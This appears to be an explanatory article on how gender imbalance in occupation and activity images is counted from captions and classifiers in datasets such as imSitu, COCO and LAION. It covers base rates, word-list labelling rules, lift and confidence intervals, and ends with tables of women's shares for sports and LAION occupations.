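# Gender imbalance in occupation and activity images, and how captions are used to count it

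## What is being counted, and what is a base rate?

Image datasets are collections of pictures used to train and test computer vision models. Many show some occupations and activities mostly with men and others mostly with women, and anyone who has the labels can measure this imbalance by counting, before any model is trained. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studies what models learn from such imbalances, gives a well-known example from imSitu, a dataset of photographs with activity labels. In imSitu's training set, men are the cooks in 33% of the cooking images and women in the rest.

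The figure describes one set of photographs, as annotators labelled them. A model trained on imSitu gets about two images of women cooking for every one of a man, but that ratio need not hold for the people who cook around the world, or for cooking photographs on the web. To build imSitu, Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi (2016, *Situation Recognition*) entered phrases about each verb into Google Image Search and asked crowd workers to keep only the pictures that showed the activity. On average, the workers kept 6.6% of them. A third of the phrases were chosen because they included the verb's grammatical subject, so some searches may have specified a man or a woman.

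The count is also small. imSitu has 126,102 images for 504 verbs, and 75,702 of those images are in the training set, or about 150 per verb. If cooking has the average number, and the images are effectively a random sample, the margin of error on a share of 67% is plus or minus seven to eight percentage points. The count may miss some cooks, because Yatskar and colleagues told workers to choose the most specific noun for the person acting, and to write "people" or "person" for groups. A cook labelled "chef" therefore falls outside a tally of men and women.

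### Shares, ratios and base rates

A *concept* is the occupation, activity or object whose images someone is counting, such as "mechanic", "cooking" or "oven". *Perceived gender* is the gender that an annotator, caption writer or classifier assigns to a person from appearance, which may differ from the person's identity. The *women's share* of a concept is then a simple fraction:

women's share = images labelled as women ÷ (images labelled as women + images labelled as men)

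For cooking in imSitu, the women's share is about 0.67. Studies usually exclude images that show both women and men, or nobody whose gender is labeled, though the exact rules differ. A *cell* is one combination of gender and concept, such as women porters. Cells can be very small even in a large collection. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) ended up with 188 images of men porters and 6 of women porters, a women's share of 3%.

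Some papers give shares and others give ratios. If women's share is *s*, the ratio of women to men is *s* to 1 − *s*, so a share of 0.25 is a ratio of 1:3. Converting back, a ratio of 1:3 gives a share of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. The same change in share changes the ratio more near the ends of the scale. A fall in share from 0.50 to 0.40 moves the ratio from 1:1 to 1:1.5, while a smaller fall from 0.10 to 0.05 moves it from 1:9 to 1:19.

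Percentage-point gaps and ratios are easy to confuse. The abstract by Zhao and colleagues describes cooking as "over 33% more likely to involve females than males". That figure is the gap between the two shares in percentage points. As a ratio, women appear about twice as often as men, which is 100% more. The same paper gives men's average share among male-leaning verbs as 0.707 and describes it as roughly 3:1, but 0.707 is closer to 2.4:1, and a 3:1 ratio would require a share of 0.75.

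A *base rate* is the women's share of a concept in a stated population of images, before any model is applied. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, sampled web images whose captions contain the word "engineer" and found that 25% of them showed women. The share was 40% when the caption also stated a gender and 10% when it did not. All three are correct base rates for engineers in the same dataset, so a base rate quoted without its population tells readers very little.

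Some shares are not base rates for anything outside their own collection. Qiu and colleagues' data has 313 cooking images of women and 334 of men, so the women's share is 48%, compared with 67% in imSitu. The shares differ mainly because Qiu and colleagues looked for a fixed number of pictures of each gender, so the two figures are not competing estimates of how often cooking photographs show women.

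*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) uses "base rate" in a second sense, to mean the proportion of each gender across a whole dataset, whatever the concept. The dataset's "overall share" is a clearer name for that figure.

### The text attached to the images

Counting requires knowing which concept each image shows and the perceived gender of the person in it. Text often supplies one or both, and the datasets differ a lot in who wrote that text and why.

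COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a collection of over 330,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with labels for 80 kinds of object. Researchers use it to train and test systems that detect objects or write captions. For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) had crowd workers write five captions for each image. Workers had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, without using proper names. None of the instructions concerned gender, so each worker could choose between "woman" and "person". One sample caption uses a gendered term for one person, "man at bat", and a neutral term for another, "umpire".

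imSitu has structured labels in place of sentences. Each image carries a verb and a short table of roles: who is doing it (the agent), with what tool, in what place, and so on. For one cooking image the table has a woman as agent, a vegetable as food, a pan as container and a kitchen as place. Three workers filled in the table for every image, and at least two of them chose the same word for 76.8% of the roles. Yatskar and colleagues made the dataset for situation recognition, the task of predicting such a table from a picture. It is old but not retired: *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, still lists it as a dataset for recognising events in images, together with an extension called SWiG that adds boxes around the participants.

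LAION is a non-profit that publishes very large web datasets under the same name. Developers use them to train models that connect images with text, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion and CLIP-type models, which score how well a picture matches a piece of text. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues released the largest dataset, LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion image-text pairs (*LAION-5B*, 2022). Its captions are alt text, the words in a web page's code that are shown if an image cannot be displayed. Screen readers read alt text aloud to visually impaired users, and search engines use it to index the page.

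People did not write alt text to describe pictures for a vision model, so it can leave out gender. Several of the captions for "president" that Seshadri and colleagues found give a name and an office but no gender word. COCO's caption writers could not name anyone, so they relied more on "man" and "woman". LAION is also a filtered sample of the web. Schuhmann and colleagues used an existing CLIP model to discard poorly matching pairs, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion, so a base rate in LAION describes only the images that passed that filter. The base rate also depends on the version of the dataset. After the discovery of links to suspected child abuse material, LAION issued a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with approximately 5.5 billion pairs according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

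With template captions, the text comes before the image. Qiu and colleagues filled in patterns such as "a woman who is a dentist", sent them to image search engines as queries, and aimed for 250 pictures per cell. Annotators then removed the pictures that did not fit. The remaining pictures, with additions from two existing datasets, make up PAO-EvalBias, a collection of 92,049 images covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. It was built to test whether the automatic scores used to grade image captions favour one gender.

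Developers now often replace noisy alt text with captions written by a model, a practice that *RICO* (2025) traces to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. For *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024), researchers had a model write new captions for about 1.3 billion web images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) generated a description of each of the nearly 200 million people detected in LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset of 400 million pairs. Machine captions do not always include gender words. In the published samples, the model describes one figure as a woman with long black hair and another as "a person with short dark hair".

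In practice, then, the concept and the gender in a count can come from quite different places:

| Images | What identifies the concept | What identifies the gender |
|---|---|---|
| imSitu, as Zhao and colleagues counted it | The verb label | The noun in the agent role |
| COCO, as Zhao and colleagues counted it | The object label | Gender words in the five captions |
| LAION, as Seshadri and colleagues counted it | An occupation word in the alt text | A classifier that looks at the image |
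| PAO-EvalBias, as Qiu and colleagues built it | The search query | The search query, with a check by annotators |

### Skewed compared with what?

Calling a women's share skewed implies a comparison, and researchers use three different yardsticks, often without saying much about the choice.

The most common baseline is equal numbers of men and women. Seshadri and colleagues define bias as any departure from 50%, and Zhao and colleagues treat a concept as leaning towards men once the share of men passes half. This baseline is easy to apply and needs no outside data, but using it means treating an even split as neutral for every concept. Qiu and colleagues argue against requiring an even split when building datasets. They say the gender mix varies between occupations and activities, so forcing a strict balance could misrepresent it.

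A dataset's overall gender share is another possible baseline, and using it can reverse the conclusion. Wang and Russakovsky show this with ovens in COCO. Men make up 56% of the oven images, so ovens lean towards men if the baseline is equal numbers. But men make up roughly 71% of the images overall. Women's share is higher for ovens (44%) than for the whole dataset (29%), so ovens lean towards women by this baseline. The same comparison works with joint frequencies. If gender and ovens were unrelated, 1.29% of the images would show both a man and an oven; the actual figure is 1.03%.

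Whether an occupation leans towards women or men depends on which dataset supplies the overall share. Girrbach and colleagues used a classifier that labelled about 42% of the people detected in LAION-400M as men and 35% as women, with the rest mixed or unclear. Excluding the rest, the women's share is about 45%. (COCO's figure is a share of images rather than people, so the two are only roughly comparable.) An occupation with a women's share of 40% would lean towards women in COCO and towards men in LAION-400M. The overall share is therefore a good baseline for finding which concepts stand out within a dataset, but a poor one for comparing datasets with each other.

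The remaining yardstick is the proportion of women among people who do the job. It suits a reader who wants to know whether pictures exaggerate the real imbalance. For engineers, 25% women is far from half, but whether it is far from the share in the profession depends on the country, the year and who counts as an engineer. Many activities have no workforce to compare with, and neither do objects such as ovens. Girrbach and colleagues point out that earlier studies of bias in models used US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures as a proxy because labels for the training images did not exist. Those figures can differ from the base rate they replace.

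I would choose the base rate to suit the question. An equal split suits questions about representation, the overall gender share in the data suits questions about what a model could learn from it, and the gender share in the workforce suits questions about accuracy. Anyone who claims that a concept is skewed should state which base rate they are using.

### Two perceived categories

Nearly all the counts in this literature sort people by appearance into two categories, women and men. Zhao and colleagues consider only a gender binary "as perceived by annotators". Qiu and colleagues say they classify gender expression, which they describe as clothing, hair length, mannerisms and makeup, because no one can tell a person's identity or biological sex from a photograph.

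Such counts have no category for non-binary people, so they include them as women or men without anyone knowing. They can also misclassify women and men when appearance misleads the labeller. Adding a third visual category would not fix this. Seshadri and colleagues warn that guessing from looks who is non-binary risks misrepresenting an already marginalised group. Girrbach and colleagues recommend that future image collections let people identify themselves, which is sensible for new photographs but of little help with the billions of pictures already gathered from the web.

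The two columns also leave out images that show both men and women, which make up 17% of the LAION-400M images with detected people, and images where people are too small, blurred or covered to classify. Girrbach and colleagues labeled these "mixed" and "unclear", then had two people check 648 of the classifier's labels. The checkers never found a man labeled as a woman, or the reverse. They disagreed with the classifier where they would have chosen "unclear" or "mixed", and in some of those cases it had relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden.

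This is reassuring about how consistently people and classifiers read appearance, but it doesn't show whether they read it correctly. Occupations add another problem, because clothing is often part of the job. If a labeller assumes that a firefighter in full gear is a man because most firefighters are men, the stereotype that the count is supposed to measure has influenced the count itself.

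## How are women and men counted from captions?

A caption count starts with a collection of captioned images and ends with a women's share for each concept. The arithmetic takes one line. The choices that can change the answer come earlier, in deciding which words signal gender and which images to leave out. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the concepts before looking at their gender split, and set a minimum number of images for each.
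2. Write a list of gender words, such as "woman", "girl" and "she", with their counterparts for men.
3. Search each image's captions for those words and label the image. The search must match whole words, because "woman" contains "man", "female" contains "male" and "she" contains "he".
4. Set aside images whose captions have words for both genders or for neither, and record how many fall into each group.
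5. For each concept, count the images labelled as women and the images labelled as men.
6. Divide to get the women's share.
7. Attach an interval that reflects how many images the share rests on.

Zhao and colleagues call the result of the division a *bias score*. For a concept *o* and a gender *g*, they define it as

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′), summed over every gender g′

where c(o, g) is the number of images that show *o* and carry the label *g*. With two genders, b(o, woman) is simply the women's share.

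The formula uses only images with a gender label, so the score describes the unlabelled images only if they have the same gender mix.

### Four ways to label an image

Zhao and colleagues used the shortest word list. They marked a COCO image if any of its five captions contained "man" or "woman", and removed images whose captions contained both words. They then dropped object types that appeared with a man or woman fewer than 100 times in the training set, which left 66 of COCO's 80 types and about 25,000 images.

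In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) joined each image's five captions into one paragraph and searched it for 14 pairs of words, including "man" and "woman", "boy" and "girl", "husband" and "wife", and "he" and "she". An image gets a label only if all the gender words in its paragraph belong to one gender.

Joining the captions into one paragraph makes no difference by itself, since a word is in the paragraph exactly when it is in at least one caption. This rule differs from Zhao and colleagues' in its longer word list. The longer list adds images that "man" and "woman" alone would miss, such as one where the only gendered word in every caption is "girl". It also excludes some images that the short list keeps, because a caption such as "a man with his daughter" now has words for both genders.

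In COCO's 2017 training set of 118,287 images, Smith and colleagues labelled 30,541 as male and 11,781 as female. The other 75,965, or 64%, got no label. That group mixes images without people, images of people whom every caption writer called "person" or "player", and images of men and women together, so its size alone is a poor measure of how many people the rule missed.

Smith and colleagues expect the labels they assigned to be mostly right, because they removed any image with a conflict. They acknowledge that misspellings and rarer gender words can leave an image unlabelled. A word missing from their list can also produce a wrong label. "Guy" is not on the list, so an image captioned "a guy and a woman on a bench" would count as showing only women.

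Word lists work less well on alt text, which often leaves gender out. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used LAION's captions only to find the occupation. They searched for 62 occupation words, kept images in which a face detector found exactly one face, and had CLIP classify the person as male or female. They discarded images that CLIP classified with a probability below 0.9, and calculated each occupation's gender split from 500 images.

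Seven people labeled 200 images to check CLIP's labels. CLIP matched the majority on 98% of the images, and the people agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.948, where 1 is perfect agreement). The 200 images included pictures made by Stable Diffusion as well as LAION images, so the check does not give a separate accuracy for web photographs.

Whether gender is counted from captions or from pictures matters a great deal for engineers. Counting from captions alone would have included only the engineers whose captions state a gender, and that group has a higher share of women than the rest. Seshadri and colleagues found those captions by looking for gender words and pronouns, and by using a program that guesses gender from first names. They warn that the program is probably less accurate for non-Western names.

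Girrbach and colleagues also identified the concept from the alt text and the gender from the image. They labelled every detected person, so they could keep a photograph of three women, which a rule allowing only one face per image would discard.

| Rule | An image counts as showing women when | Images left out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, COCO | At least one caption has "woman" and none has "man" | Both words, or neither |
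| Smith and colleagues, COCO | The captions have at least one of 14 feminine words and no masculine one | Words for both genders, or neither |
| Seshadri and colleagues, LAION | It has one face, and CLIP's probability for "female" is at least 0.9 | No face, several faces, or a less certain label |
| Girrbach and colleagues, LAION-400M | A classifier labels people in it as female and nobody as male | Both genders, or no clear gender |

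### Ten images, two answers

The choice of word list can change the count considerably. Suppose a collection has ten images of baking, each with one caption for simplicity.

| Caption | "Man" and "woman" only | All 14 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A man kneads dough | Man | Man |
| A man slices his loaf | Man | Man |
| A man and his daughter roll pastry | Man | Left out |
| A man watches a girl ice a cake | Man | Left out |
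| A woman takes bread from an oven | Woman | Woman |
| A woman decorates her cake | Woman | Woman |
| A lady carries a tray of rolls | Left out | Woman |
| A girl stirs batter | Left out | Woman |
| A boy cuts out biscuits | Left out | Man |
| A baker stands by an oven | Left out | Left out |

Counting only "man" and "woman" gives two women and four men, so women make up 33%. Counting all 14 word pairs gives four women and three men, so women make up 57%. The same baking images and captions therefore show mostly men or mostly women, depending on the word list.

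A classifier that worked from the pictures could also label the baker by the oven as a woman or a man. If the baker is a man, and the two images of a man with a girl remain excluded, the count becomes four for women and four for men.

The short list leaves out every child pictured alone, which may or may not suit the purpose of the count. It also wrongly counts the image of the man watching a girl ice a cake as a man's, even though the girl is doing the baking. Both lists label whole images, so neither identifies who is doing the activity.

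The overall share of women in real collections may shift much less. For COCO as a whole, it is 27.8% with Smith and colleagues' labels, close to the 29% that Wang and Russakovsky found with Zhao and colleagues' labels. The comparison is rough because the two teams did not label exactly the same images. The lists could still give different results for particular concepts, especially those that often involve children or couples.

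### The pipeline for LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues had about 376 million images because some links in LAION-400M no longer worked when they downloaded it in September 2022. They first ran YOLO11, an object detector that draws a box around each person it finds. They set a low threshold for accepting a box, to miss as few people as possible. One annotator checked 200 images and judged the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In another 10%, a box surrounded something that was not a person, and in 7.5%, a person had no box.

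The team then removed boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels. They chose that cutoff by gradually shrinking 1,286 pictures of people to find the smallest size at which a model's gender labels still matched human labels about 90% of the time. Just under 200 million boxes remained, in 107.5 million images.

There were too many boxes to label by hand, so the team trained a classifier. Three existing vision-language models first sorted a sample of three million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. The team then drew 25,000 boxes per category, nearly all from those on which the three models agreed, though for about a quarter of the mixed boxes only two did. Most of these boxes were used for training. On the 10,000 held out for testing, the classifier was right 97.2% of the time.

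That figure is probably too high for the dataset as a whole. The models agreed on only about 73% of the sampled boxes, and the test boxes came almost entirely from those, so the test has few hard cases. The test labels also came from models, so the test mainly measures how well the classifier reproduces their consensus.

Two datasets with human labels provide an independent check of the classifier, but only of how well it distinguishes women from men. Its accuracy was 95% on Phase and 90% on FACET. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower score to errors in FACET, because the predictions of several other models differed from 10% to 13% of its gender labels, and some of those labels looked wrong on inspection. This is plausible, but models trained on similar web data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not prove that the labels are wrong.

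The human check of 648 images is the most direct evidence because it used LAION-400M itself. It found no confusion between men and women. The team chose those images to cover all the gender and race labels, so the disagreement in that sample is not an estimate for the full dataset.

For each concept, the team retrieved every image whose alt text contained the word, used the labels to keep those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the women's share. They did this for 2,261 words from one published list of social categories and 356 from another, all of which appear at least 100 times in the dataset.

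Searching alt text for an occupation word can return the wrong pictures and miss relevant ones, and better gender labels fix neither problem. Alt text containing the word "baker" may describe someone who bakes or someone whose surname is Baker. The search misses a photograph of a baker if the alt text gives only the name of the shop.

### Adjusting for the dataset's overall share

*Lift* expresses the comparison with a dataset's overall share as a ratio. If women make up 40% of a concept's labelled images and 30% of the whole dataset's, then:

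lift = women's share of the concept ÷ women's share of the whole dataset = 0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 1.33

A lift above 1 means that women appear with the concept more often than their overall share would predict. *Pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, is the logarithm of the same ratio, usually written in terms of probabilities:

PMI = log [ P(woman and concept) / (P(woman) × P(concept)) ]

In the example, PMI is log 1.33, or 0.29 with natural logarithms. Zero means no association, and a negative value means women appear less often than expected. Girrbach and colleagues use PMI to find which topics are associated with which groups of people. They also report percentage changes from the dataset's baseline, which equal lift minus 1. For instance, men appear with crime-related words 57% more often than expected, a lift of 1.57.

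Zhao and colleagues made no such adjustment and kept one half as the dividing line. Wang and Russakovsky object to this with an invented dataset of 120 images, in which 90 show one group and 30 show the other. If we call the larger group men and the smaller one women, a certain activity appears in 30 of the men's images and 20 of the women's. Men appear in 30 of the 50 images of the activity, or 60%, so by the one-half rule it leans towards men. But the activity appears in only a third of the men's images and in two-thirds of the women's. Men are the majority only because the dataset has three times as many images of them.

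Their replacement test compares how often women and the activity occur together with how often they would if the two were unrelated. Women doing the activity make up 20 of 120 images, or 0.167. If the two were unrelated, the expected rate would be the product of their overall rates, 0.25 × 0.417, or 0.104. The observed rate is 1.6 times the expected rate, a lift of 1.6, so the activity leans towards women.

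The one-half rule and the adjusted test give different results whenever women's share for a concept falls between one half and their overall share in the dataset. In COCO, that range is about 29% to 50%, and it includes objects such as ovens.

Lift can mislead in an unbalanced dataset because its maximum differs by gender. If women make up 30% of the images, a concept that appears only with women has a lift of 3.3 for women, while an equally one-sided concept that appears only with men has a lift of 1.4 for men. When ranking concepts by lift, it therefore helps to report the plain shares as well.

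The adjusted test also causes a problem when researchers build it into a score for bias amplification and use that score to judge models. *DPA* (2024) reports a simulation with many combinations of skewed data and skewed predictions, in which Wang and Russakovsky's score stayed at zero whenever the dataset was balanced, however skewed the model's predictions were. When the test is used only to describe the data, "no lean" is the correct result for a balanced dataset.

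### How uncertain is a share?

A share based on seven images is less reliable than one based on 40,000, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain each share is. The usual textbook formula, the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of labelled images. It is unreliable when the share is near 0% or 100%. If none of 20 images shows a woman, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

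Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the Wald interval behaves erratically far more often than statisticians had appreciated, and that textbook advice about when it is safe cannot be trusted. For small samples they recommend the Wilson interval or one called the Jeffreys interval, and for larger samples a close relative of Wilson's, the Agresti–Coull interval. With large counts the methods give almost the same answer, so Wilson's formula can serve throughout:

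centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. The formula shifts the centre of the interval slightly towards one half, and the shift is larger when there are few images. If there are no women in 20 images, the interval is 0% to 16%.

| Images of women among labelled images | Women's share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
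| Invented baking images, all 14 pairs: 4 of 7 | 57% | 25% to 84% |
| Engineers in LAION, Seshadri and colleagues: 103 of 500 | 20.6% | 17.3% to 24.4% |
| COCO 2017 training set, Smith and colleagues: 11,781 of 42,322 | 27.8% | 27.4% to 28.3% |

We cannot tell from the baking count whether the concept leans toward women or men. The 20.6% for engineers comes from Seshadri and colleagues' full results, while the 25% quoted earlier comes from their paper's opening example. They do not explain the gap, but two random samples of 500 could differ by that much by chance.

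Requiring a minimum count gives only modest protection against sampling error. If 50 of 100 images show women, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Girrbach and colleagues' threshold of 100 counts appearances of the word before they remove images without people or with both genders, so a concept just above the threshold may have far fewer than 100 usable images.

The interval's meaning depends on how the images were chosen. Seshadri and colleagues drew a sample, so their interval shows how far their share might be from the share in all the matching LAION images. Smith and colleagues went through the whole training set. Their 27.8% is exact for the images they labelled, and the interval matters only to someone who treats COCO as a sample from a larger set of similar photographs.

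Neither interval allows for labelling errors. In the baking example, these errors moved the figure from 33% to 57% without any sampling, and the narrow range for COCO excludes the 64% of images without a label. Wilson's formula also assumes that the images are independent, but ten shots from one photo session provide less information than ten unrelated photographs.

Bootstrapping can handle such groups. The analyst draws many random samples from the data, allowing repeats within each, and recalculates the share for each sample to see how much it varies. Drawing whole photo sessions instead of single images accounts for the overlap. The same method gives an interval for lift. Wang and Russakovsky recommend bootstrapping for fairness measures in general, having found that 25 of 48 recent fairness papers reported a measure without error bars.

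## Which occupations and activities are most lopsided?

Dietitians, housekeepers and receptionists are among the occupations most heavily skewed toward women in web images, while firefighters, electricians and mechanics are among those most heavily skewed toward men. The size of the imbalance varies between collections, and for some jobs the majority gender does too. Hairdressers, for instance, are mostly women in LAION but mostly men in a dataset built from other photographs.

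Ranking occupations and activities by gender imbalance requires image collections built without targets for each gender. PAO-EvalBias was designed to include equal numbers of women and men, so it cannot be used for this ranking.

### Verbs, and objects that stand in for them

Zhao and colleagues dropped imSitu verbs that mostly don't involve a human agent, such as "wagging" and "rearing", which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 images. Men are the majority for 64.6% of these verbs, or about 137, and their average share among those 137 is 0.707, about 2.4 men for every woman. One gender has a share of at least 0.7 for 46.95% of all 212 verbs, or roughly 100.

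Driving, shooting, coaching and tuning lean heavily towards men, with a women's share of 12% for tuning. Shopping, washing, microwaving and cooking lean towards women, as does serving, but only mildly, with a women's share of 60%.

Each verb has only about 150 training images, so a verb close to the 0.7 threshold could easily cross it in another sample. The 64.6% also depends on which verbs are included. imSitu's verbs come from FrameNet, a database of word meanings, and each verb counts once, however often people photograph the activity.

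COCO labels objects, not activities, so a snowboard serves as a proxy for snowboarding. Zhao and colleagues found that 86.6% of the 66 objects they kept, or about 57, appear more often with men. For 25 of them, men's share is at least 0.7. Tennis rackets, snowboards, boats, keyboards and computer mice lean towards men, while knives, forks and spoons lean towards women. Objects are a rougher guide to activities than verbs are, because a fork on a table is weak evidence that the woman in the picture is cooking, or even eating.

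*Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2021) repeated the COCO count with a longer list of gender words and kept only images of one person. The result barely changed, with 90% of objects appearing more often with men than with women and an average male share of 0.65. Surfboards are an extreme case, because 90% of images containing one show only men.

Most of COCO's objects lean towards men largely because COCO has about three images of men for each image of a woman. An object with no connection to gender would have a women's share of about 25%. The average object has a share of 35%, so it leans slightly towards women compared with the dataset as a whole. One possible reason is that a kitchen photograph can add to the counts for knives, forks, spoons, bowls and ovens, while a surfing photograph may add only to the count for surfboards. Surfboards have a women's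 share of about 10% (a lift of 0.4), so they lean towards men whether compared with an even split or with the dataset's 25%.

Some of the surfers' gender labels may be guesses. Tang and colleagues checked a sample of their labels and found that most of the errors were on images where the person was hard to make out. They say COCO's caption writers tended to infer gender in such images from the setting or from stereotypes.

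### Sport and posing

Sport is just as lopsided in Google Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million web images with alt text. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) present Phase, a set of annotations for 35,347 people in 18,889 of these images. Three crowd workers annotated each person.

The workers judged gender from a crop of the person, so the background could not influence them, and judged the activity from the whole image. Cropping avoids part of the problem with COCO's captions, although clothing remains visible. The workers agreed closely about gender (Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely about activity (0.65).

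Garcia and colleagues report how common each activity is among women and among men. Sport accounts for 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men. Posing accounts for 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men. These percentages are not women's shares, because men make up 63.6% of the people in the dataset and women 35.1%. To convert them, each percentage has to be weighted by the size of its group:

women's share of sport = (0.351 × 0.051) ÷ (0.351 × 0.051 + 0.636 × 0.269) = 0.095

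Women make up between 9% and 10% of the people doing sport and 53% of the people posing. Posing is twice as common among the women as among the men, but women are only 36% of the people in this dataset, so someone posing is about as likely to be a man as a woman. Dividing women's share of each activity by 36% gives a lift of 1.5 for posing and 0.27 for sport.

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 32,000 images for testing vision models, has counts for individual sports. Trained annotators labeled 50,000 people in the images, assigning each to one of 52 classes, such as skateboarder or nurse. They also recorded whether each person had more stereotypically male attributes, more stereotypically female ones, or attributes outside that binary. FACET's shares are of people, not images.

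| Activity | Collection | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer players | FACET | 3% (34 of 1,136) |
| Basketball players | FACET | 8% (134 of 1,613) |
| All sport | Google Conceptual Captions | 9% to 10% |
| Skateboarders | FACET | 10% (88 of 906) |
| Surfboards | COCO | about 10% |
| Runners | FACET | 20% (117 of 586) |
| Climbers | FACET | 21% (92 of 447) |
| Gymnasts | FACET | 56% (316 of 568) |
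| Cheerleaders | FACET | 80% (314 of 392) |

The three collections come from different sources and use different labelling methods, so their agreement on a figure of around 10% is fairly good evidence that photographs of sport mostly show men. But the balance varies widely between sports. A developer who counted only "sport" would miss that images of gymnasts and cheerleaders show more women than men.

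*The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017) reports a preliminary check of gender balance in video clips of 400 kinds of action. In 340 of them, neither gender dominated or gender was mostly impossible to tell, for example because only hands were visible. The other 60 include dunking a basketball and shaving a beard, which are mostly male, and cheerleading and filling in eyebrows, which are mostly female.

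The 60 actions are 15% of the 400, much lower than the 47% of imSitu's verbs with a share of at least 0.7. This doesn't show that video is more balanced, because the other 340 actions include an unknown number for which nobody could count women and men. Some imbalances are also reasonable, such as having more men than women shaving their beards.

### Sixty-two occupations in LAION

Seshadri and colleagues published the women's share for 62 occupations, using 500 images each from the English-language part of LAION-5B. The table shows the occupations with the highest and lowest shares and some from the middle, with Wilson intervals.

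| Occupation | Women's share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 13.0% | 10.3% to 16.2% |
| Firefighter | 14.6% | 11.8% to 18.0% |
| CEO | 15.0% | 12.1% to 18.4% |
| Mechanic | 17.6% | 14.5% to 21.2% |
| Janitor | 20.4% | 17.1% to 24.2% |
| Engineer | 20.6% | 17.3% to 24.4% |
| Programmer | 23.0% | 19.5% to 26.9% |
| Doctor | 40.8% | 36.6% to 45.2% |
| Athlete | 44.8% | 40.5% to 49.2% |
| Painter | 52.6% | 48.2% to 56.9% |
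| Graphic designer | 52.8% | 48.4% to 57.1% |
| Photographer | 55.0% | 50.6% to 59.3% |
| Teacher | 63.0% | 58.7% to 67.1% |
| Hairdresser | 79.2% | 75.4% to 82.5% |
| Nurse | 88.8% | 85.7% to 91.3% |
| Receptionist | 91.4% | 88.6% to 93.6% |
| Housekeeper | 91.4% | 88.6% to 93.6% |
| Dietitian | 95.2% | 93.0% to 96.8% |

Of the 62 occupations, 39 lean towards men and 23 towards women. Men have a share of at least 70% in 18 of them, and women in 10. Yet the four most lopsided occupations all lean towards women: dietitian, receptionist, housekeeper and nurse.

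The proportion of occupations that lean towards men, 63%, is almost the same as for imSitu's verbs. This is probably a coincidence, because Seshadri and colleagues chose occupations to cover a range of gender mixes, and a different selection would give a different proportion.

Painter and graphic designer are the only occupations whose intervals include 50%. With 62 intervals, however, about three should miss the true share by chance, so the direction of the imbalance is also uncertain for occupations whose intervals stop just short of 50%, such as athlete and photographer. The intervals for manager, firefighter and CEO overlap too much to rank them reliably.

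Women's overall share in LAION-400M is about 45%. If it is similar in LAION-5B, each of the 62 occupations leans toward the same gender whether the baseline is that overall share or an even split, because none has a share of women between 45% and 50%.

These shares cover only pictures that meet the one-face rule, so a firefighter in a breathing mask or a group of mechanics would not count. The occupation words also cover more than one job. The captions for "president" include the president of a business association and a basketball team's president of operations, and those for "teacher" include teachers of percussion, guitar and art. "Manager" is probably at least as broad, since it could mean the manager of a shop, a band or a football team.

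### How much the word matters

Several of the 62 occupations are near-synonyms, which makes it possible to see how far the wording affects the women's share.

| Occupation | Women's share | Similar occupation | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 40.8% | Physician | 39.4% |
| Lawyer | 27.6% | Attorney | 29.2% |
| Journalist | 38.4% | Reporter | 44.4% |
| Chef | 28.0% | Cook | 35.0% |
| Writer | 30.2% | Author | 42.8% |
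| Nutritionist | 83.6% | Dietitian | 95.2% |
| Janitor | 20.4% | Housekeeper | 91.4% |

Two samples of 500 can differ by up to about six percentage points by chance, so the differences between doctors and physicians and between lawyers and attorneys could be chance. The gap of nearly 13 points between writers and authors is too large to be chance, so a share quoted for people who write books is ambiguous unless the search word is given.

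Janitors and housekeepers both clean buildings, but their gender shares are 71 points apart. English speakers often use "janitor" for men and "housekeeper" for women, and people also do the two jobs in different places. The share for a combined "cleaners" category could fall anywhere between the two, depending on the mix of pictures.

Cooking also shows why activities and occupations need separate counts. Women are two-thirds of the people cooking in imSitu, but in LAION they are 35% of cooks and 28% of chefs. imSitu's annotators recorded whoever was cooking, at home or at work, whereas people usually reserve "chef" for someone who works in a professional kitchen. The two datasets also come from different sources, which may explain part of the difference.

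In some fields, women's share tends to fall as the status of the job rises. In medicine, it is 89% for nurses, 68% for pharmacists, 41% for doctors and 30% for surgeons. In education, it is 63% for teachers and 28% for professors. The pattern does not hold everywhere, since women make up 65% of supervisors and only 45% of assistants. Women's share varies just as widely in the performing arts, where jobs have no obvious ranking by status. Women are 22% of comedians, 23% of musicians, 58% of singers and 81% of dancers.

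### The same jobs in other photographs

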